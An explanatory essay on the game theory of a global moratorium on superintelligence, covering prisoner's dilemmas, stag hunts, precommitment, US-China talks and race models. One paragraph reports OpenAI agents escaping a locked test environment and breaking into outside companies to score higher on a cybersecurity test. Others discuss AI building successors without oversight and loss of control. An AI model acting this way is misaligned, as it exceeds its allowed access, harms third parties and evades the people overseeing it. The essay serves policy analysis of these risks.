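# Precommitment and unilateral defection in a global AI moratorium

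## What a global AI moratorium would ask, and of whom

A global moratorium on advanced AI would be an agreed worldwide halt to developing AI beyond a stated level of capability, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Proposals usually target superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all relevant domains, or the systems that might lead to it.

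Models below the capability limit would stay in use. Hospitals could keep using scan-reading software, and programmers could keep using coding assistants. Companies would have to stop training anything more capable, including systems they never meant to release.

A moratorium is difficult mostly because it has to be global. A ban on whaling still saves whales when one country ignores it. But if superintelligence is dangerous because its makers could not control it, or because it would give them power over everyone else, then one maker is enough to create that danger. If ninety-nine capable actors keep the moratorium and one breaks it, the moratorium only delays the danger. Defection means developing AI that the moratorium forbids, whether or not the actor signed it.

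Negotiators would also have to define what the moratorium prohibits. Nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists, so they would probably need a stand-in, such as the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) used in training. Public appeals for a halt have been much less precise.

### A halt, a slowdown, and the option to slow down later

People in this debate use "pause", "pacing" and "slowdown" almost interchangeably, though the words can mean quite different things. A halt stops work above a set threshold, while a slowdown lets it continue at a lower rate. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. By that definition, a halt is the most severe form of pacing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in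 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for something much milder, a slowdown in which progress "will still seem fast".

An even milder proposal is to build the option to slow down. Governments and companies would prepare the means to slow down later, such as inspection methods and agreed rules, without doing so now.

These differences affect what counts as cheating. Under a halt, any training run above the threshold is a breach. Under a slowdown, inspectors must judge whether a developer is moving faster than its allowance permits, which leaves more room for dispute. An option to slow down imposes no limit to breach, which probably explains some of its appeal to rivals. But it postpones the hard bargaining until somebody wants to use the option, perhaps when the dangerous capability is close and the temptation to continue is strongest.

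### The calls for restraint, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and today's systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4, as the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a halt.

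The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 800 people had signed by its release on 22 October, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right.

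A prohibition that is lifted only when certain conditions are met lasts as long as the danger does, while a six-month pause might end sooner. But someone has to judge whether the conditions have been met, and the statement doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached consensus, or which country's public has to agree. A government that wanted to resume development could announce that the conditions had been met, and the others would have no agreed way to dispute it.

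In 2026, calls for a pause began to come from inside the AI companies. The chronology in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* starts on 7 April, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. At the same time, it reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might be nearing the point of building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

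*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, followed a week later. It opened with more than 1,200 signatures and has since reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. They ask only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" the world would need to deliberately pace "the frontier of automated AI development". They fear that this automation, in which AI systems do AI research, could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society may need "the option to buy time".

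So this is a call for the option, and most readers took it that way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The signatories also disagree about what comes next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlighted a comment by Danny Sawyer at Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Sutskever commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

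The signatories say they turned to a government because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Their claim carries weight because they see the race up close. It is also convenient for companies to believe, since a firm that would rather keep going has good reason to say it cannot stop alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The claim about pressure needs closer examination, and game theory provides useful terms for it.

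### Why stopping alone looks like a bad move

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, as when two shops on the same street each decide whether to open on Sundays. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, taking everything into account. For a shop owner, that includes takings, tiredness and the value of a day off.

| What the shops do | Rival shopkeepers | Shopkeepers who are friends |
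|---|---|---|
| Both close | 3 each | 6 each |
| One opens, the other closes | 5 for the open shop, 0 for the closed one | 5 for the open shop, 0 for the closed one |
| Both open | 1 each | 1 each |

If one rival closes her shop, the other gets 5 by opening and 3 by closing, because the open shop takes the closed shop's customers. If one opens, the other gets 1 by opening and 0 by closing. Opening is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the other rival does. Both open and get 1 each, although they would both prefer that both close and get 3 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only her own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

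Now suppose the two shopkeepers are friends whose families spend Sundays together when both are free. The only payoff that changes is the one for closing together, which is now worth 6, more than the 5 from opening alone. Each shopkeeper therefore does best to close if the other closes and, as before, to open if the other opens. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. It has no dominant strategy and two Nash equilibria, a good one in which both close and a bad one in which both open.

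Trust determines which of the two outcomes the friends reach, and the table shows how much they need. Let p be one shopkeeper's estimate of the chance that her neighbour will close. On average, closing is then worth 6p to her and opening is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, so closing is the better choice when p is above one half. For the rivals, closing is worth only 3p, which is less than 4p + 1 whatever p is, so no amount of reassurance would make closing the better choice.

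Here, "close" stands for refraining from building superintelligence and "open" for building it. Axios called the laboratories' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and it may be, but the competitive pressure that the signatories describe does not prove it. The shop that closes alone gets 0 in both versions of the table, so one would expect reluctance to go first in either game. The games differ in what a company or a state would do if it were certain that all the others had stopped.

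The signatories' comments on *Pacing the Frontier* don't settle whether a moratorium is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is true of both games. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. His reason makes most sense in a stag hunt, where the obstacle is doubt about what the others will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals may keep going even when they know they would all be better off stopping.

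Precommitment is one way out for the rivals. It means taking a step now that removes or penalises a later option, so that others can rely on one's future conduct. A commitment device is the arrangement that makes the step binding, such as a law, a deposit or a lock built into hardware. Suppose each rival shopkeeper leaves money worth 3 points with the town clerk and loses it if she opens on a Sunday. Opening alone now yields 2 points, less than the 3 from closing, and opening against an open neighbour yields −2, less than the 0 from closing. Closing is now the dominant strategy, as it would be with any deposit worth more than 2 points. The scheme fails if she can get the money back on Saturday night or if nobody checks whether the shop is open. Friends in the stag hunt can manage with a conditional pledge, a promise to refrain that takes effect only if named others refrain too. This spares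 each of them the risk of closing alone, provided that each can see what the other does.

### Where the two leading governments stand

By late November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had met three times that year. Public accounts of the meetings mention talks, an alert channel and an understanding about military decisions, but no limit on what either country may develop.

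The dialogue and the channel date from the Washington summit in late September. They are meant to let each government alert the other to serious AI incidents and let officials from both exchange views on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

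The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for their AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which call it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" respectively. The White House said the two sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, including chatbots. Anyone drafting a moratorium on superintelligence would first have to define what the word covers.

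Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify a call. Nearly two months later, on 17 November, public statements still gave no indication of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could be valuable after an accident, but even a well-run one carries only what a government decides to send, and a state with a secret project would have no reason to use it.

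In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what Washington wanted from its AI dialogue with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the plan included no commitment to slow development.

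The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the forum that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The pool reports behind IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) have "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because opposition to robust regulation would rule out strict domestic rules as well as a treaty. In both versions, he added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

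He also told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi was more supportive of joint rules. He had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July, and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on keeping AI under human control. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

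The most definite result came out a day later, when Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement concerns only the use of AI in war, so both countries could honour it fully and still build whatever models they liked.

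Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would a government in a stag hunt that did not expect the other side to stop. Public remarks made between rounds of bargaining are also poor evidence of what either government would accept in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

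### Who could break it

Even if the two governments agreed to a halt and others joined them, the parties could still defect. A government might sign and then run a secret programme, or fail to notice what a company on its territory was training. Parties at least want something from the agreement, so the others can ask them to put something at stake before it starts and to let inspectors in.

Outsider states, which never joined the moratorium or have left it, have no deposit to lose. The parties can still commit in advance to how they will treat an outsider that builds what they have forbidden, for instance by refusing to sell it chips, but the outsider must then decide whether to believe them.

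Individuals are the hardest to include in a moratorium, because millions of strangers cannot negotiate conditional pledges with one another. A treaty binds states, and it reaches individuals only through the laws that states pass and enforce. Those laws may be enough as long as the most advanced training requires enormous data centres, which few people have. Open weights complicate this because they are the published parameters of a trained model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Axios describes Chinese open-weight models as closing the gap with American ones and pushing advanced capabilities beyond any one company's or government's control.

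A precommitment that restrains one of these actors may not restrain the others. A deposit large enough to keep a signatory compliant gives an outsider no reason to refrain. A threat of sanctions that would stop a government outside the agreement would do little to deter someone with a downloaded model and rented chips. As the cost of building a forbidden system falls, more of the people who could build one will have made no commitment at all.

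## Working out whether each state gains by defecting

In the example of the two shopkeepers, changing a single payoff turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For states, the payoffs are estimates that depend on what it would be worth to build superintelligence first, how likely the attempt is to end in catastrophe, and how bad that catastrophe would be. People who have thought hard about these questions give very different answers, so it helps to know which answers change the type of game the states are playing.

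### An example with two equal states

Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or refrain. A state that wins safely gets a prize of 1, and the loser gets 0. If only one state races, it has a 15% chance of catastrophe, meaning that it loses control of what it builds. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 20% because both cut corners. Each state loses L in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If both refrain, each gets 0.5, which can stand for an even chance of a safe prize later or for the value of a world that neither dominates.

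A state that races alone then gets 0.85 − 0.15L, an 85% chance of the prize minus a 15% chance of the loss. When both race, each gets 0.40 − 0.20L. A state that waits while the other races gets −0.15L.

| Loss (L) | Both refrain | Race alone | Both race | Wait while the other races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.60 | Stag hunt |
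| 10 | 0.50 | −0.65 | −1.60 | −1.50 | Restraint is dominant |

With a loss of 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. With a loss of 4, a state that expects its rival to refrain gets 0.50 by refraining and only 0.25 by racing, but it still races if it expects the rival to race. With a loss of 10, refraining is better whatever the rival does, though only narrowly if the rival races.

When the loss L is above about 2.3, the cooperation threshold, a state does better to refrain if its rival refrains. When L is above 8, the unilateral threshold, it does better to refrain even if its rival races. Between the two thresholds, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same, and the probability required falls quickly as L grows. It must be more than 71% when L is 3, more than 44% when L is 4, and more than 15% when L is 6.

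On the same figures, with a loss of 1, a state gains 0.20 by racing if its rival refrains and 0.35 if its rival races. A commitment device would therefore make restraint dominant only if each state staked more than 0.35, over a third of the value of winning. If winning means lasting military supremacy, it is hard to think of anything a government could deposit that would be worth that much. With a loss of 4, a conditional pledge would be enough.

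The cooperation threshold depends only on what a state gets by racing alone and by refraining together with its rival. It does not depend on how bad losing would be, which people who favour racing usually stress. A state that fears losing more needs more confidence that its rival will refrain, but this fear cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes this point with a similar model, in which the race becomes a stag hunt at a 10% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The multiple looks large because the post measures payoffs from the status quo, whereas the example here measures them from losing. At a 15% risk, the post's threshold of 5.7 is equivalent to 2.3 in the example.

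The value of the moratorium itself matters more. If the states expected it to last indefinitely and valued it at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the cooperation threshold would rise from 2.3 to 4.3. Negotiators can therefore weaken the incentive to defect by credibly promising both sides a share of later benefits.

### When one state is ahead

Real rivals are seldom equal, and neither can be sure who would win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include both complications in a model meant to answer critics who say that self-interest rules out a moratorium. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has itself called for a moratorium. Their model has five quantities:

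- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states and can exceed 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead is worth. When σ is close to 0, the state that is ahead almost always wins.
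- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains a head start of 1 − s, or 0.15. If the states are otherwise equal and σ is 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

The safety level of 0.85 implies a 15% risk of catastrophe, which the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, which covered more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The questions were about advanced AI in general, so the 15% figure for a state that races is the authors' own judgement.

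They find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both states race, and no other outcome is stable. Trust is a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

The boundaries come from the appendix, which gives the value of C at which a state is indifferent between pausing and racing. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ. A state joins a rival's pause when

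C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

For two equal states, q is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
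| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

On the first row's assumptions, equal states are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. Anyone who takes catastrophe to mean human extinction will probably put C well above 1.6.

If one state has a lead that would win it the race 88% of the time when both make the same choice (Δ = 0.2, with the other values as in the first row), the laggard joins a pause only if C exceeds 3.6. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning under a joint pause and can raise that to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. The leader pauses even against a racing rival once C exceeds 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is Subversion. Above 3.6, both pause and the leader does not need to trust the laggard, so a moratorium between unequal states depends mostly on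 persuading the one that is behind.

There is a catch in what the model means by a pause. A paused state goes on developing superintelligence with full precautions, and it may still win. Against a racing equal it does so 18% of the time, which cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. This is the only reason why pausing alone ever pays in the model. A state that had really halted would have no such chance. If it cannot win, and two racers are no more dangerous than one, racing is always the better reply to a racer, and Safe Harmony disappears. (In the earlier example, restraint became dominant only because the second racer added five percentage points of risk.)

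### Whether growing fear makes a moratorium stable

Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their formulas only partly support this.

If governments come to think that a catastrophe would be worse than they had assumed, C rises and may pass the cooperation threshold. If it does, they are in Trust, where mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so two governments that both fear a catastrophe can keep racing because each expects the other to.

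If governments come to think a catastrophe is more likely, the effect on a moratorium depends on why. In this model, states that take more risk move faster. When racing carries a 30% risk, a racer beats an equal that has paused 95% of the time, which makes a joint pause easier to sustain but pausing alone much harder to justify. In the earlier example, taking more risk brings no advantage, and doubling both risks lowers both thresholds, to 0.7 and 3. News that superintelligence is harder to control than people thought should therefore help a moratorium more than news that rivals are cutting corners to get ahead.

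Mutual restraint also requires both states to be worried enough. Suppose one state in the earlier example puts the loss at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state expects this, so it does better by racing too (−0.40 against −0.60 for holding back). It would hold back only if its estimate of the loss passed the unilateral threshold, and the other state would still race.

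As evidence that concern is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Their latest example of government action is the network of safety institutes agreed in Seoul in May 2024. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 and spoke against regulation at APEC last month. The alert channel that he and Xi set up in September is only weak evidence of rising concern.

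The public is still worried. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But governments choose whether to race, and American policy has not followed public opinion.

### Why other models disagree

The results of other models of the race range from nearly hopeless to fairly encouraging, mostly because the models use different assumptions about what will happen if a state holds back.

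*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which no team can stop. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

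When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls by half, two teams run no risk.

If the two bitter rivals learn how capable they are, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. This is weak evidence against having rivals inspect each other under a moratorium, because inspectors would check whether anyone was building at all, and these teams are all building already. The result also depends on giving disaster a payoff of 0, which at full enmity is no worse than seeing a rival succeed. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, C is 0, far below the point at which equal states would pause together.

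Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reduce the question to one inequality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The state that develops it first gets A and the other gets B. A state that keeps to its normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

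(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt when c is larger. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, for example, the dividing line is a cost of 1.8. The authors do not estimate c, so despite the title they leave open which game the United States and China are playing.

In the RAND model, a state that expects its rival to accelerate will always accelerate too. It pays c either way, so it may as well compete for the prize. The authors acknowledge that this would change if two accelerating states were more dangerous than one. They also assume that one of the two will certainly develop AGI, so their cooperative outcome is a normal pace of development and never a halt. (In a version with many rounds, the returns from earlier AI systems can also help to sustain cooperation.)

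*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the first state to deploy AGI ends the race. That state pays an investment cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which happens with probability π. If the system is unsafe, both states are ruined and each loses D. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same for leader and follower, so it cancels out when a state compares the two positions. If the winner takes everything, a state deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

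If the prize is 1, the risk of ruin is 15%, the loss from ruin is 10 and the investment cost is 0.1, a state's expected payoff is −0.75 from leading and −1.50 from following. A rational state therefore deploys a system, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built one. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the suicide region.

D cancels out only if we assume that the rival will deploy, at the same risk, if this state does not. If both states could hold back, D matters again, because they would avoid the risk entirely by doing so. Tan accepts something close to this when he writes that a state would put safety first if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy.

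He argues that fear could make things worse when a state does expect its rival to go ahead. A state that considers itself the more careful of the two gains a "saviour premium" by getting there first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of a safe outcome. If it puts its own chance at 85% and its rival's at 75%, and D is 10, the premium is worth as much as the prize. A frightening accident that raised D would raise the premium too. Bessent's remark that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models follows the same reasoning.

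Tan's remedies are to make the leader liable and to give the follower a share of the prize. In a winner-takes-all race, his equations require the leader's liability to equal the full loss from ruin. A shorter formula in the paper gives zero in this case, which contradicts the condition it comes from. Sharing looks more practical. If the follower gets half the prize, leading has no advantage.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that racing is self-defeating if, as the racers assume, superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. If the makers lost control of the system, they would face something able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would have the means to take over their own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple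 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for refraining while the other races. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it believes its rival is more than 11% likely to refrain, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

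The result relies on defensive realism, the view that states care above all about survival and do not seek domination for its own sake. Suppose survival is worth 1, subjugation and catastrophe are both worth 0, and the risks are the same as in the earlier example. The expected values are then 1 for mutual restraint, 0.85 for racing alone, 0.40 for a mutual race and 0 for refraining while the other state races. This is a stag hunt, as it would be at any risk above zero, but a state does better by refraining only if it is at least 73% confident that the other will refrain too. The dangers of war and of a coup would lower that threshold, but nobody has measured by how much. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

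Katzke and Futerman expect little from precommitment because they think no realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They rely instead on verification to supply the missing trust, which can work only if the game is a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain so much. They suggest that domination may require a very long lead, which would be hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model or copy it by training on its answers. They place AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out the most capable states. Rivals could also sabotage the leader's data centres. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might still create a huge lead, but the authors argue that it would also make the leader more likely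 to lose control of its AI.

They express the argument in payoffs. In the usual account, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and waiting while the rival races 0. They lower the mutual race to 1 because it is dangerous, and racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But racing is still never worse than restraint, since it ties if the rival refrains and does better if the rival races. For a true stag hunt, racing alone would have to be worth less than 3. They give a reason it might be when they note that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. Even a modestly smaller prize seems to help, since reducing W from 1 to 0.7 halves the cooperation threshold in Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

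### What people do when everyone stands to lose

In a stag hunt, we cannot predict from the payoffs alone whether the players will cooperate, but laboratory games give some idea of what people do. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised one about climate change, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes in detail. Each member of a six-person group received €40, and the group had ten rounds to collect €120, with each player giving €0, €2 or €4 per round. Players kept whatever they had left if the group reached the target. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. Five of the ten groups succeeded when the risk was 90%, one of ten at 50% and none of ten at 10%.

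A player who contributed a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. A player who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 at the highest risk (90%), €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. So the groups responded to the size of the risk much as the two-state models would predict. But half of the groups facing the 90% risk still failed, even though success was worth five times as much as failure.

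Players in this game can make up for one another's low contributions. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which 630 students played in groups of 6 or 18, with some of the larger groups acting through elected representatives. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who gave little and left fairer ones to cover the shortfall. No state could rescue a moratorium this way, because if one state builds a superintelligence, the others can't offset it by holding back.

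In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups of ten behave when nobody knows the exact threshold for catastrophe. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this line of research. Groups that know the threshold can usually coordinate to stay on the safe side of it. When the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and catastrophe is "all but guaranteed", although players still contribute more than they do when there is no threshold.

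Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it, so states in a moratorium face the harder version of this game. A limit on training compute would make the game easier, because each state would know what counts as compliance even if the danger actually began above or below the limit. A state that wanted to continue could still argue that the limit was too low.

Milinski was cautious about applying his results to governments. He told the news agency IPS that cooperation declines as groups get larger and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated. His students also knew the exact odds of disaster, which governments dispute, and they didn't answer to voters or generals. A student who gave nothing saved at most €40 and gained no power over the other five, so these games leave out the winner's prize, which would be a state's main reason to defect.

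## Counting everyone who must refrain, including individuals

A moratorium on superintelligence is an extreme example of what economists call a weakest-link good, since a single defector is enough to defeat it. A sea wall around an island is another example, because its lowest stretch determines how well it protects the island. Models with two states leave out the companies, research groups and individuals who could also defect. Whether a moratorium holds depends on how many of them there are as well as on their motives.

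### How small chances add up

Suppose n actors could each build superintelligence, each has a chance p of defecting in any given year, and their choices are independent. The chance that nobody defects in t years is then (1 − p)^(nt). With 1,000 actors at 0.1% a year, the chance that nobody defects in the first year is 0.999^1000, or 37%. With ten actors at 1% a year, the chance that nobody defects in ten years is also 37%. For the 1,000 actors, the ten-year chance is about 1 in 22,000.

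For a moratorium to have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, each of ten actors could have at most about a 0.1% chance of defecting per year. With 1,000 actors, the limit for each falls to about 1 in 95,000 per year. Nobody could measure or certify a risk that small in a person or a company.

When the individual chances are small, the chance that at least one actor defects depends almost entirely on their sum. One state with a 10% chance of defecting adds about as much risk as a hundred companies with a 0.1% chance each. Inspectors with limited staff should go wherever they can reduce the total most, which might mean one government ministry or many small laboratories.

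The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same events tempt everybody, such as a war scare, a discovery that makes training cheaper, or a rumour that somebody has already started. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is tempted, and in the tenth each of the 1,000 actors has a 1% chance of defecting. The average is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of a year without a defection rises from 37% to 90%, and the chance of ten such years in a row is 35%. There is still an average of one defector a year, but they now come about ten at a time, in the year when the other parties are probably least able to deal with them.

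Who counts as an actor also matters. A thousand engineers who depend on one company's data centre are closer to one actor than to a thousand, and any of them could expose a secret project.

### Why well-meaning actors go ahead too often

In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia. Many other people could have done the same and had not. He reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person who takes it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value.

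In their model, each actor considers a project whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V, so each actor forms an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The errors average zero and all the actors want what is best for everyone. If V is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an actor goes ahead by mistake whenever its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five actors does so is 58%. The same formula gives the other figures here:

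| Number of actors | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 74% |

The average of a thousand estimates of a project's value would be very close to the truth, but whether the project goes ahead depends on the highest one. With enough actors, somebody will favour even a terrible project.

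In practice, errors are correlated because AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments. If everyone made the same error, five actors would behave like one and the 58% would fall to 16%. The true figure for a group of laboratories is presumably between the two.

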